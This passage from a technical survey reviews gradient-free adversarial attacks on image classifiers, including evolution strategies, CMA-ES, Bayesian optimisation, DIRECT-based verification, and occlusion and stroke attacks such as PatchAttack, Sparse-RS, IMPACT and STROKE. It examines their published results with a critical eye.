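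Suh and colleagues therefore mix the two estimates and use a check to limit the weight of the exact gradient. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), uses a statistical test for signs of jumps and falls back on loss values alone when the test fails. Both papers study control problems in simulated physics, but the same mathematics applies to a renderer and a classifier.

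Reinforcement learning extends the method to discrete choices. The attacker learns a policy, which assigns a probability π(θ; v) to each possible attack and has adjustable numbers v, and uses the loss as the reward. The gradient of the average reward is

∇ᵥ E[ L(θ) ] = E[ L(θ) · ∇ᵥ log π(θ; v) ]

The formula differentiates only the probabilities. An attacker can't place something halfway between a bicycle and a dustbin, but can raise the probability of choosing the dustbin from 50% to 51%. If the policy is a bell curve of width s centred on v, the formula becomes the smoothed gradient derived above. A policy that takes the image as an input can also use what it learned from earlier images, so the effort of training it may be worthwhile over many attacks. If the reward depends only on whether the attack succeeds, though, the policy learns nothing until it tries an attack that succeeds.

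### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy draws candidates from a bell curve, scores them, and moves the curve towards the better ones. The simplest version, (1+1), keeps the best θ so far and tries one random neighbour at a time. If the neighbour scores better, the search moves there and multiplies the step size s by 1.5. If not, it stays put and multiplies s by 1.5^(−1/4). One success and four failures leave s unchanged, so s grows when more than a fifth of attempts succeed and shrinks when fewer do.

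An evolution strategy that adapts its step size can still do worse than random sampling. Barbany Mayor compared it with worst-of-10 random sampling on an ordinary MNIST network, allowing one rotation and two shifts. With ten runs per image, accuracy was 37.6% under the evolution strategy and 27.2% under random sampling. Giving the evolution strategy 100 runs did not help, while a grid search reduced accuracy to zero. He suggests that the worst transformations lie near the limits of the permitted range, where a normal distribution centred on the unchanged image places few candidates.

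Covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA-ES, also learns the shape of the curve. Venkatesh and colleagues give a simplified form. In each generation, the attacker draws candidates θᵢ from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix C, which records how far each parameter varies and which parameters vary together. The attacker keeps the k candidates with the highest loss, gives each a weight wᵢ in proportion to its loss, scales the weights to sum to 1, and updates

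C ← Σ wᵢ (θᵢ − μ)(θᵢ − μ)ᵀ

μ ← μ + a · Σ wᵢ (θᵢ − μ)

where a is a learning rate and both updates use the old mean. Take two parameters, a camera's horizontal and vertical angle, with μ = (0, 0) and two equally weighted survivors at (2, 1) and (1, 1). With a = 1 the new mean is (1.5, 1). The new variances are 2.5 and 1, and the covariance is 1.5, so later candidates that turn the camera further also tend to raise it. Measured around the new mean, the variances would be only 0.25 and 0, and the search would narrow just as it began to make progress.

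A covariance matrix for d parameters has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, or 28 for 7 parameters and 153 for 17. The search needs enough candidates to estimate them. If the simplified formula receives only seven candidates for 17 parameters, the next generation can vary in at most seven directions. The full algorithm avoids this by carrying over part of the old matrix, but it still learns slowly.

Barbany Mayor tried to train MNIST networks against CMA-ES with six parameters and 12 runs per image, which allowed only two updates of a covariance matrix with 21 independent entries. Two versions ended with 9.8% accuracy even on unmodified digits, no better than guessing. He attributes this to the matrix never settling. Another likely cause is his rule for keeping the matrix's determinant at 1. As printed, the rule divides the matrix by its determinant, which does not make the determinant 1 in six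 dimensions and can make the matrix enormous. Without the rule, the networks reached 32% to 34% on unmodified digits and less than 1% under worst-of-10, so the small budget was also a problem.

### Alternating between search and gradient steps

Venkatesh and colleagues observed that a gradient may be useless for crossing the whole space and still point uphill nearby. Their algorithm, Alternating Evolutionary Sampling and Descent, therefore adds gradient steps to CMA-ES:

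1. Draw a set of candidates from the current normal distribution.
2. Improve each candidate with a few steps of PGD, changing only the parameters that have a gradient.
3. Score the improved candidates by their loss.
4. Update the mean and covariance from the best of them.
5. Record the best candidate so far, and start again.

They tested it on their three-dimensional traffic signs, rendering each sign 200 times to train a small classifier. One version of the attack controlled the 7 camera and light parameters, and another controlled all 17. The attacker could change each parameter by up to 20% of its range. The classifier was correct on 95% of unattacked test images, and its robust accuracy was as follows:

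| Attack | Runs per image | 7 parameters | 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 225 | 60% | 38% |
| CMA-ES | 225 | 53% | 32% |
| Random search with gradient steps | 225 | 51% | 23% |
| Alternating algorithm | about 225 | 46% | 20% |
| Grid search | about 16,300 | 35% | not feasible |
| Grid search with gradient steps | about 15,300 | 27% | not feasible |

The alternating algorithm was the strongest attack at the small budget, but it left 46% of images correctly classified, while a larger search could reduce this to 27%. At least 19 of every 100 images therefore looked robust only because the search stopped early. Most of the gain over plain random search came from the gradient steps. When the attack already used these steps, replacing random search with covariance adaptation lowered accuracy by only 5 more points with 7 parameters and 3 with 17.

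For adversarial patches, CMA-ES chooses the position, which has no gradient, and PGD optimises the printed pattern. To save runs, the attacker optimises the pattern at one position, then moves it to the other candidate positions to score them. This favours the first position and may undervalue a better one. The attack still reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier to 22% with 4-by-4-pixel patches and 50 runs per image, compared with 28% for random positions with gradient steps.

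The researchers then used each attack for adversarial training. The table shows the robust accuracy of the resulting traffic-sign classifiers, with one column for each attack used in testing. The tests used about 15,300 runs per image for 7 parameters and 50,000 for 17.

| Images used in training | 7 parameters: grid with gradient steps | 17 parameters: alternating algorithm | 17 parameters: random search with gradient steps |
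|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, no attack | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Random search | 73% | 31% | 52% |
| CMA-ES | 89% | 38% | 64% |
| Random search with gradient steps | 80% | 55% | 73% |
| Alternating algorithm | 89% | 63% | 73% |

Training on unlimited random scenes protected the classifier much less than training on attacked scenes. Two methods developed for pixel noise reached only 28% and 30% with 7 parameters, barely above the undefended classifier.

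It is less clear whether the alternating algorithm is the best choice for training. With 7 parameters, it tied with plain CMA-ES, even though CMA-ES was a weaker attack. With 17 parameters, it led by 63% to 55% when the researchers tested with the alternating algorithm itself, but tied at 73% when they tested with random search and gradient steps. A model may do better against the attack it was trained on, which could partly explain the 8-point lead. But the alternating algorithm was also the stronger test, lowering every model's accuracy further, and a weak test can hide a real difference. A strong attack unrelated to either training method would help settle this, but a grid search is infeasible with 17 parameters.

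The patch results have the same limitation. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, all the models were tested against the alternating algorithm. Accuracy was 60% after training against that same algorithm, 56% after training against random positions with gradient steps, and 5% after training against CMA-ES alone. CMA-ES clearly failed, because it had to find the pattern without gradients. The 4-point difference between the other two methods could be chance, since it was measured on 1,000 test images.

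### Bayesian optimisation

When each query is expensive, as with a printed object that somebody has to photograph, it makes sense to spend more computation on choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the losses measured so far. The usual choice, a Gaussian process, gives a predicted loss m(θ) and an uncertainty u(θ) for every untried θ. One common rule is to try next the θ with the highest

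m(θ) + b · u(θ)

where a larger b favours unexplored regions. The attacker runs the real model there, adds the result and refits.

Most Gaussian processes predict the loss at untested points by assuming that it varies smoothly. A jump in the loss violates that assumption, and with many parameters the measured points are too far apart to predict much. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports a test of simulated physical attacks on models that recognise targets in radar images. With equal numbers of loss evaluations, a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates good candidates, had the highest success rate. Bayesian optimisation, which relied on a Gaussian process, did much worse than the other methods, and the researchers suspect that the Gaussian process fitted the loss poorly.

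The tree-structured Parzen estimator, a different kind of Bayesian method, models where good and bad candidates tend to lie instead of predicting the loss. *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition* (2026) compares it with CMA-ES and random search for attacks on images of mathematical text. Random search was consistently the most effective, perhaps because it explored more widely. The researchers had narrowed the search space before running the optimisers, which left less room for a more sophisticated method to improve the results.

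### Dividing the space with a bound on the slope

None of the methods so far can tell an attacker that nothing worse remains to be found. That requires an assumption about the loss between the tested points. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant K limits its rate of change:

|L(θ) − L(θ′)| ≤ K · ‖θ − θ′‖

If a box of parameter values has centre c, and r is the largest distance from c to any point in the box, then the loss inside the box is at most L(c) + K·r. An attacker who knows K can discard every box whose upper bound is below the highest loss already found.

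K is usually unknown for a neural network. DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", is an algorithm from 1993 that works without it. It starts with one box containing the whole range and cuts it into thirds. The old centre is also the centre of the middle third, so the loss there doesn't need to be measured again. The algorithm then further divides every box whose limit L(c) + K·r would be the highest for at least one positive value of K. A small K favours boxes where the measured loss is already high, and a large K favours big boxes that the search has barely explored. On the row of pixels, DIRECT tests position 10, then 3.3 and 16.7, and reaches the maximum loss on its third run.

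Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, built their tool GeoRobust on DIRECT. GeoRobust divides more boxes per round than DIRECT, because a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of images in little more time than one. They attacked a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet with rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and changes in scale of up to 10%, four parameters in all. Accuracy fell from 74% to 46% under both GeoRobust and a large grid search, and to 49% under random sampling. GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image on average. It was thus only modestly better than random sampling at finding errors, and its distinguishing feature is the guarantee it provides.

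That guarantee weakens quickly as parameters are added. After T rounds, the gap between the best loss found and the true maximum is less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/d)

To halve this limit, the attacker needs about 8 times as many rounds with 3 parameters, 128 times as many with 7, and 131,072 times as many with 17. In the worst case the algorithm tests as many points as a full grid. Wang and colleagues also report a running limit on the true worst case, calculated from the steepest slope seen so far. If the loss is steeper somewhere between the tested points, this limit can be wrong, so an image that GeoRobust marks as verified is not unconditionally proven robust.

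Jumps remove the guarantee, because no finite K covers them. Theau and Ducoffe, who used GeoRobust to attack runway detection, state three conditions for the guarantee to hold in their system. The same detected runway must remain the most confident one throughout the range, the predicted corners must move at a limited rate, and the corners must never form an arrangement that prevents the solver from calculating a stable position. They left out sideways shifts because these could change which detection ranks first. Where the conditions fail, GeoRobust can still find real errors, but it can't rule out worse ones.

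They also report that within ten rounds, the boxes selected for division covered less than 20% of the range of roll angles, and they describe the rest as mathematically safe. This claim is too strong because DIRECT only postpones the boxes it does not select and, as Wang and colleagues explain, eventually divides every one of them.

### Recent attacks and comparisons of optimisers

Attackers still use gradient-free search for physical attacks. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker makes a small scratch on a camera's lens or cover. Bright lights then produce streaks that mislead a model estimating distances. The attacker cannot adjust the scratch afterwards, so they optimise its physical parameters over a whole sequence of driving images, using a substitute model's outputs but no gradients. In digital tests, the streaks made vehicles appear up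 to 32% closer or 36% farther away.

The loss function can matter more than the optimiser. Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven global optimisers on pixel noise, all with default settings, 500 candidates per generation and up to 500 generations. With changes of up to 0.2 per colour value on CIFAR-10, a genetic algorithm succeeded on 57% of images when it maximised only the classifier's error, and on 97% when the loss also included a small penalty for the size of the change. The penalty raised the weakest optimiser's success rate from 10% to 62%. Without it, every success on CIFAR-10 came at the first step, from random starting noise, before any optimisation. The success rates suggest that the test included only about 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 from ImageNet, too few to rank optimisers with similar results.

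Rankings from untargeted attacks may not carry over to targeted ones either. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) presents a method that moves candidates towards a weighted average of the group. The method was competitive on untargeted pixel noise but unsatisfactory when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder for any search because far fewer images produce the chosen label.

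Search without any gradient information tends to fail when there are tens of thousands of parameters. In *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025), CMA-ES alone failed to find a satisfactory adversarial image with more than 30,000 parameters. A full covariance matrix for that many parameters would have at least 450 million entries. The researchers succeeded when they used CMA-ES for a fast start and then switched to a method that learns an approximate gradient from queries. Venkatesh and colleagues had combined search and gradients in a similar way, but they could compute the gradient directly.

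## Covering parts of an object

An occluder can mislead a classifier by hiding pixels that support the right answer or by adding a colour or pattern that supports a wrong one. A plain grey card over the front of a bus mostly removes evidence, while a zebra-striped card placed on the empty road beside the bus mostly adds misleading evidence. Many attacks do both, and the attack success rate alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

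Comparing three pictures helps to separate the two effects. Let M be the classifier's margin, its score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. Picture A is the original, B has a plain grey card on it, and C has a patterned card in the same place. Then

M(A) − M(C) = [ M(A) − M(B) ] + [ M(B) − M(C) ]

The first bracket measures how much hiding the pixels lowers the margin, and the second measures how much the pattern lowers it further. If the three margins are 4, 1.5 and −0.5, hiding the pixels lowers the margin by 2.5 and the pattern lowers it by another 2, and only the two together change the label. The split is approximate because no filling is perfectly neutral. A grey card adds edges and corners that were not in the original picture, and these may cause some of the drop attributed to hiding the pixels.

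### The same mask with different fillings

In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) ran a comparison of this kind with random occlusion and no attacker. They used photographs of 196 types of car and covered up to 90% of the image with irregular, cloud-shaped masks. They filled the masks with either uniform grey or cut-outs of vegetation, rubble or smoke from real photographs. The classifier combined DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, with a small network trained on unoccluded cars.

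Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or grey did. At equal coverage every filling hides the same amount of the picture, so the difference has to come from what the filling adds. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the classifier fit this explanation. They stayed on the visible parts of the car under grey masks, but often moved to the occluder under vegetation and rubble. Since leaves are not evidence for any particular model of car, they seem to have disrupted the classifier without favouring a specific wrong answer. An attacker can achieve a stronger effect with a chosen pattern.

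Gijzen and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. Their program compares each part of a test image with reference pictures of unoccluded cars and paints the parts that look out of place grey. It also uses the average anomaly score to estimate how much of the image is covered, and picks a classifier trained with about that much grey masking. They scored each system by the area under its accuracy-versus-coverage curve. The full method scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier trained on clean images and 18.5 points higher than one trained on images covered with vegetation.

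Painting leaves grey doesn't reveal the car behind them, so the masking step can help only by removing a distraction. The gains also include the effect of choosing a suitable classifier, so they overstate the effect of masking. The program also has more trouble finding the occluder as coverage increases. When coverage rose from 20% to 80%, its score for separating covered from uncovered pixels fell from 95.6% to 66.8% for vegetation and from 94.4% to 58.4% for rubble, on a measure where 50% is chance.

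### Plain rectangles and textured squares

An attacker can choose where the occluder goes. Fawzi and Frossard did this in 2016 with plain rectangles, whose positions and shapes they searched by Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random walk that always accepts a better candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, replaced the random walk with reinforcement learning. Their policy chooses the corners of three rectangles one coordinate after another. For an untargeted attack its reward is

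log(1 − p) − area/σ²

where p is the model's probability for the right class and σ sets the penalty for covering more of the image. One version used grey rectangles, and another also chose their colours.

A third version added texture. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers made 30 texture images that imitate its surface patterns, such as the stripes of a lionfish. The policy picks one of these textures, cuts a square from it and places the square on the image. If the model still gives the right answer, a new policy adds another square.

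The results below are for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It classified 72.8% of them correctly before the attack.

| Occluder | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Area covered | Success of targeted attack | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grey rectangles, random walk | 0.4% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 71.5% |
| Three grey rectangles, learned policy | 0.0% | 6.6% | not reported | not reported |
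| Three coloured rectangles, learned policy | 0.0% | 5.4% | 25.9% | 18.5% |
| Textured squares, 2% of the image each | 0.3% | 3.1% | 97.6% | 7.8% |

The second and third rows differ only in the colour of the rectangles. Grey rectangles were enough to make the network wrong on every image. Choosing the colours reduced the covered area by about a fifth, from 6.7% to 5.4% of the image, averaged over four networks. This suggests that an untargeted attack with a few large rectangles works mostly by removing evidence.

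Targeted attacks better test whether the shapes add evidence for another class, because covering part of a bus does not normally make it look like a lionfish. Three coloured rectangles produced the chosen label on about a quarter of images, and textured squares produced it on nearly all of them. The random walk with grey rectangles reached 23%, but it had to cover more than two-thirds of the picture. It may have left visible the few fragments that happened to resemble the target. A person might not recognise the original object with so little of the image visible, in which case the attack has not preserved the true label.

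The last two rows differ in more than texture. The targeted attack could use up to ten textured squares, which it searched for one at a time. More pieces give an attacker more freedom even when each piece is plain, so the rise from 26% to 98% overstates the effect of texture.

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues also attacked a network trained on images whose textures had been randomly replaced, which forces it to rely more on shape. Textured squares reduced its accuracy from 73.7% to 0.5% or less, and targeted attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images, although the researchers had expected the network to resist the squares. The network may still have used texture, or the squares may also have contained useful shapes.

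### Random search over position and pattern

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used random search instead of a learned policy. The search keeps one patch, changes either its position or its pattern at each step, and accepts the change only if the loss improves. New positions come from a square region around the current one, and this region shrinks over time. The pattern starts as random squares of saturated colour. The search repaints smaller and smaller squares within it, and near the end it changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time.

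The random-search attack fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images in untargeted tests, using a single 20-by-20-pixel patch (0.8% of the image) and up to 10,000 queries. Under the same limits, the textured attack from *PatchAttack* fooled it on 49.0%. Random search did nearly as well as a gradient attack with full access to the model, which reached 82.2%. When the gradient attack instead estimated the gradient from queries, it reached only 40.6%.

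The difference was much larger for targeted attacks with patches of 40 by 40 pixels. Random search succeeded on 55.6% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 94.8% for the gradient attack. Choosing which part of an object to cover takes only a few numbers for the position, whereas building evidence for a chosen class involves setting 4,800 colour values.

Two further experiments by Croce and colleagues show how much added evidence can do on its own. In one, they optimised a patch of 50 by 50 pixels on small batches of training images, then pasted it at random places into new images. It produced the chosen label on 70.8% of images for VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Because the patch covered a random 5% of each image, it could not succeed by hiding a specific feature, so nearly all of its effect must have come from its pattern. The pattern was specific to the network, however.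 Patches made by a gradient attack on a ResNet produced the chosen label in at most 3.3% of cases on VGG-16.

In the other experiment, the attacker could recolour any 50 pixels, which make up 0.1% of the image and hide almost nothing. ResNet-50 still misclassified 95.8% of the images attacked with random search, including those it had misclassified before the attack. A gradient attack adapted to the same rule raised its error to only 81.2%. The choice of pixels is discrete, and random search handled it better.

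A patch's position affects how often an attack succeeds, even when the pattern stays the same. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports that using a map of the objects in an image to place a patch raises attack success by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed positions, including on adversarially trained networks. The gain could come from covering the object or from putting the pattern where the network is most sensitive, and success rates alone cannot distinguish between these causes. *Query-Efficient Decision-based* (2023) describes an evolutionary search that optimises a patch using only the model's final label, so an attacker doesn't need the model's scores.

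### IMPACT

Earlier attacks usually fixed some properties of the occluder in advance, such as its shape or the number of pieces. *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) optimises the shape, position, number and pattern of the occluders together. This would normally mean a very large search space, so the method first encodes the occluders with fewer parameters.

The search has two phases. The first uses differential evolution to change both the covered region and its colours. Differential evolution makes a new candidate by adding a multiple of the difference between two existing candidates to a third. The second phase keeps the region fixed and improves the colours with an evolution strategy. A separate step merges nearby pieces into connected, irregular patches, which are easier to print and attach than scattered pixels.

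According to results that later researchers took from the IMPACT paper, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 96.4% of images when it could cover 2% of the picture and make 10,000 queries. It made the model output a label chosen by the attacker on 57.8%. In the same comparison, random search with one patch fooled the model on 93.6% of images and produced the chosen label on 20.0%. Being able to vary the shape and number of patches therefore made it only slightly easier to cause an error, but almost tripled the success rate of targeted attacks.

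### STROKE step by step

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of an object with thin, single-coloured rectangles that resemble scratches or pen marks. All strokes in an attack share one length and one width, so the search chooses six numbers per stroke: two for the centre, one for the angle and three for the colour.

In the main untargeted test at 2% coverage, each stroke is 24 pixels long and 2 wide. It covers 48 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so it takes about 21 strokes that don't overlap to cover 2% of the image. Together they have 126 adjustable numbers, compared with 3,074 for a printed square of the same area whose position can also be adjusted.

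An untargeted attack minimises the model's probability for its original answer, and a targeted attack maximises the probability of the chosen label. The attack needs these probabilities but no gradients. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 25 random strokes and try each one on the image. Add the one with the best result, even if it is slightly worse than adding nothing.
2. Repeat until the average coverage over the whole batch of images reaches the threshold, or the number of strokes reaches a fixed maximum.
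3. Remove one stroke, redraw the others, and try 25 random replacements. Keep a replacement only if it improves on the result before the removal.
4. Move on to the next stroke and continue until the queries run out.

An untargeted attack on an image stops as soon as the label changes. The adding phase accepts the best of its 25 proposals even if that proposal is not an improvement, so it can place a stroke that helps only in combination with a later one, like the first sticker on the bicycle with two wheels.

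The refining phase matters most when the attacker can cover very little. With strokes of 18 by 2 pixels on ResNet-50, refinement raised the success rate at a nominal 1% coverage from 64.0% after adding alone to 84.6%. At 2% coverage, it raised the rate from 95.6% to 99.4%.

The main results below are for a nominal 2% coverage and 10,000 queries. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the picture into square tiles and compares them with each other.

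| Attack and goal | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE, untargeted | 98.4% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| IMPACT, untargeted | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Random search, one patch, untargeted | 93.6% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| STROKE, targeted | 43.0% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| IMPACT, targeted | 57.8% | 35.4% | 48.2% |
| Random search, one patch, targeted | 20.0% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

STROKE needed an average of 796 queries per image for the untargeted attack on ResNet-50. This average counts each failure (1.6% of images) as 10,000 queries, so the successful attacks took about 650 on average. On four other networks, two convolutional and two transformer, it succeeded on 98.4% to 100% of images.

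### What the strokes do

The targeted results seem to contradict the finding that plain rectangles cannot add much evidence, but the number of pieces probably explains the difference. For targeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues use strokes only 6 pixels long, so about 84 of them fit into the 2%. Each stroke has one colour, but 84 strokes with separate colours and angles form a pattern, so whether an occluder counts as plain depends on the whole arrangement.

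Other results suggest that strokes do more than hide pixels. On ResNet-50 at a nominal 1% coverage, strokes of 24 by 1 pixels succeeded on 92.8% of images and strokes of 18 by 2 on 84.6%. Filling that area takes 21 of the thinner strokes but only 14 of the thicker ones. On ViT-B/16, doubling both the stroke width and the permitted area, with the same number of strokes, changed the success rate from 95.8% to 95.2%. If hiding pixels were the main mechanism, doubling the area should have helped. The number of separately placed pieces seems to matter more than the area they cover.

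Colour made a smaller difference. White strokes fooled ResNet-50 on 95.2% of images in 1,125 queries, and randomly coloured strokes fooled it on 98.4% in 796. On ViT-B/16 the rates were 91.4% and 95.2%. These results don't show that the attack works mainly by hiding parts of the object, because a white line on a dark object is also a conspicuous new feature. A cleaner test would keep the stroke positions that the search found but fill the strokes with the surrounding colours, which would hide nearly as much while adding few new edges.

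The exact shape is not critical. Circles and ellipses with about the same area as an 18 by 2 stroke succeeded on 95% to 98% of images for both networks, while the strokes succeeded on 99.4% for ResNet-50 and 96.8% for ViT-B/16.

### Whether the limit is really 2%

STROKE does not limit how much of each image it covers. It stops adding strokes when average coverage across the batch reaches 2%. Images that fooled the model after only a few strokes get no more but still count toward this average, so harder images can end up with more than 2% covered.

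Suppose that half the images change label after five strokes, which cover 0.48% of the picture. The average coverage reaches 2% only when the other half are each about 3.5% covered, which takes about 37 strokes. If nine-tenths of the images stopped at 0.5%, the remaining tenth could reach 15.5% before the average hit the 2% threshold. The maximum number of strokes, which is a different limit from the one in the tables, may end the phase earlier.

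The published query counts show that this problem occurs in practice. An image that takes q queries receives at most q/25 + 1 strokes, since each addition uses up to 25 queries. On VGG-16, STROKE needed an average of 176 queries, which gives at most 8 strokes per image on average and a mean coverage of about 0.8%. If all 500 test images formed one batch, average coverage never came near 2%, so the threshold never stopped the attack from adding strokes to any image. An image that took 1,000 queries could have received up to 40 strokes, covering as much as 3.8% of the picture.

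The same calculation also supports STROKE's results, because the average attack on VGG-16 covered much less than the nominal limit. Only the last few successes are in doubt, but those successes separate the strongest attacks from each other. On ResNet-50, STROKE leads IMPACT in the main comparison by 2 percentage points, or 10 images out of 500. Counting successes only on images with less than 2% coverage would show whether this lead is real.

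### Comparisons with IMPACT and random search

Gupta and colleagues ran STROKE themselves but copied the other results in their main comparison from the IMPACT paper. The two sets of experiments may have used different test images and counted queries differently. When Gupta and colleagues reran the random search on ResNet-50 at 1% coverage, it succeeded on 83.3% of images, compared with the published 88.2%. On ViT-B/16 at 2% coverage, the rerun succeeded more often than the published version (94.3% against 91.8%) but used almost twice as many queries. Differences of a few points in the main comparison are therefore unreliable, but those for targeted attacks on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 are too large to explain this way.

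They also reran all three attacks on ResNet-50 with the same images, hardware and query counting:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Random search, one patch | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

This comparison still does not control for the area each attack covers, so it doesn't settle the ranking by success rate, but the difference in speed is much clearer. STROKE was about 100 times as fast as IMPACT and 3.5 times as fast as the random search. IMPACT used almost the same number of queries as STROKE, so it must have spent most of the extra time on work between queries. The time saved matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to test many models or generate attacked images during training, but it matters little to someone attacking an online service that charges by the query.

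### Adversarially trained networks

STROKE also succeeded in every case against two ResNet-50 networks that had been adversarially trained to resist pixel noise. It needed an average of 381 queries for the network trained with an L2 bound of 3.0 and 243 for the one trained with an L∞ bound of 4/255, both fewer than for the standard ResNet-50.

Adversarial training unsurprisingly failed to protect them, because strokes exceed the L2 bound used in training for the same reason as the small grey card did. A single stroke of 24 by 2 pixels that changes each of its 144 colour values by 0.3 already has an L2 norm of 3.6, which is above that bound.

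It is less clear whether adversarial training made the networks more vulnerable, because they may have been less confident before the attack. If a network gives the right class 45% and the next class 40%, a small change in these scores changes the label, whereas a network that starts at 95% needs a large one. Comparing only images with similar gaps between the top two classes before the attack would separate low confidence from a special weakness to strokes. Standard networks also vary widely. The attack needed 176 queries on VGG-16 and 180 on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, both fewer than on either adversarially trained ResNet. The coverage problem applies here too, since the two averages allow at most 16 and 11 strokes per image, or about 1.6% and 1.0% coverage, so the 2% threshold probably never took effect.

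An older result from Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues is similar to STROKE's. They attacked a larger ResNet that had been adversarially trained and that also filtered noise from its internal features. Its accuracy was 61.6% on clean images and 45.5% after 100 steps of PGD. Three coloured rectangles reduced its accuracy to zero while covering an average of 0.48% of the image. For the standard networks in the same study, the rectangles had to cover 4.1% to 6.2%. The average may include images that the network already got wrong, where almost any tiny patch would do, but the difference is far too large for that alone to explain.

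Textured squares had the opposite result. With squares of 2% each, targeted attacks succeeded on 84.0% of images for the adversarially trained network and 97% to 99% for the standard ones. Training against pixel noise may make a network rely less on fine texture and more on a few large features. Added textures would then affect its predictions less, but a small occluder could hide or disrupt the features it depends on. The networks also differed in size, so this is only a hypothesis.

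PatchGuard, a defence designed for patches, did better. It limits how much of the image each internal feature can depend on and masks suspicious features. STROKE succeeded against it on 55.2% of images and averaged 4,817 queries. Most of that average comes from the failures, which count as 10,000 queries each, while successful attacks took only about 610. A larger query budget would probably not have helped much, because STROKE tended to break the defence early or not at all.

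### Photographs of the attacked images

In all of these experiments, the attacker edits a digital file and has exact control over every pixel. In a preliminary physical test, Gupta and colleagues also photographed attacked images with a smartphone from 20 centimetres away, without tilting it, and sent the photographs to a ResNet-50. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46%. Under a similar protocol, IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%, so IMPACT was slightly more successful than STROKE in photographs despite being less successful on digital files.

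This may be because the strokes are so thin. If the image is 10 centimetres wide, a stroke of 24 by 2 pixels is about 11 millimetres long and 0.9 millimetres wide. Slight blur, or resizing the photograph for the classifier, can mix such a thin line with its surroundings. IMPACT's connected patches have more interior area that this mixing doesn't reach.

Rephotographing a picture can also change its label, so the 46% success rate can be attributed entirely to the strokes only if the classifier recognises photographs of the unaltered images. The test was also an easy case, because the camera stayed at a fixed distance without tilt and the light did not vary. Someone who draws marks on a real object cannot control where a camera will see them from.

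These success rates also do not carry over to people or to current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. STROKE's targets choose from a fixed list of labels, and their architectures date from 2015 to 2022. A fair comparison would test people, vision-language models and STROKE's targets on the same attacked images and on images with the same number of randomly placed strokes. Comparing the two sets of results would separate the difficulty caused by the covered area alone from the difficulty caused by a weakness specific to the network that the attacker searched.

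## Changing pose, viewpoint and light

Turning an object, moving the camera or dimming a lamp can change every pixel of the object at once, unlike covering part of it.

### From a scene to a picture

A renderer stores an object as a mesh, which is a list of triangles, and a texture, which is an image wrapped around the mesh. It also needs a camera, lamps, a background and a material for each surface, which determines how the surface reflects light. To draw the picture, the renderer goes through these steps:

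1. Rotate and shift every corner of the mesh. A corner at v moves to R·v + t, where the matrix R combines three rotations and t holds three shifts.
2. Project the corners onto the image plane. Dividing by the distance from the camera makes distant objects smaller.
3. Find the triangle nearest to the camera at each pixel.
4. Compute the colour of the pixel from the texture, the material and the light.

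For a matt surface, the last step is

colour = texture colour × (a + b · max(0, cos φ))

where a is the strength of the background light, b is the strength of the lamp, and φ is the angle between the direction of the lamp and the surface normal, the direction in which the surface faces.

Suppose a bus is 160 pixels long in the picture and tilts sideways by 8°. Its ends move by about 11 pixels, and its windows, wheels and edges all land on different pixels. If the same turn brings a side panel from 60° to 52° away from the lamp, cos φ rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and without background light every pixel of that panel becomes 23% brighter. Both changes come from the tilt angle, the only number the attacker changed, so the attacker cannot keep the wheels' new position while undoing the change in brightness.

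### Random poses of 30 familiar objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a renderer to look for poses that make image classifiers fail. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a jeep, and the rest were things found near traffic, such as a park bench and a German shepherd. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, correctly classified 83.2% of ordinary views of these 3D models and 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so poor rendering is unlikely to explain the failures that followed.

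The pose had six parameters. Three set the object's position (horizontal, vertical and distance from the camera), and three set its rotation. Yaw turns an upright object left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it sideways. Alcorn and colleagues drew three million random poses per object, a third under each of three light levels, against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 was correct in only 3.09% of poses. The rate was 0.29% for the jeep, 3.48% for the school bus and 49.88% for the umbrella.

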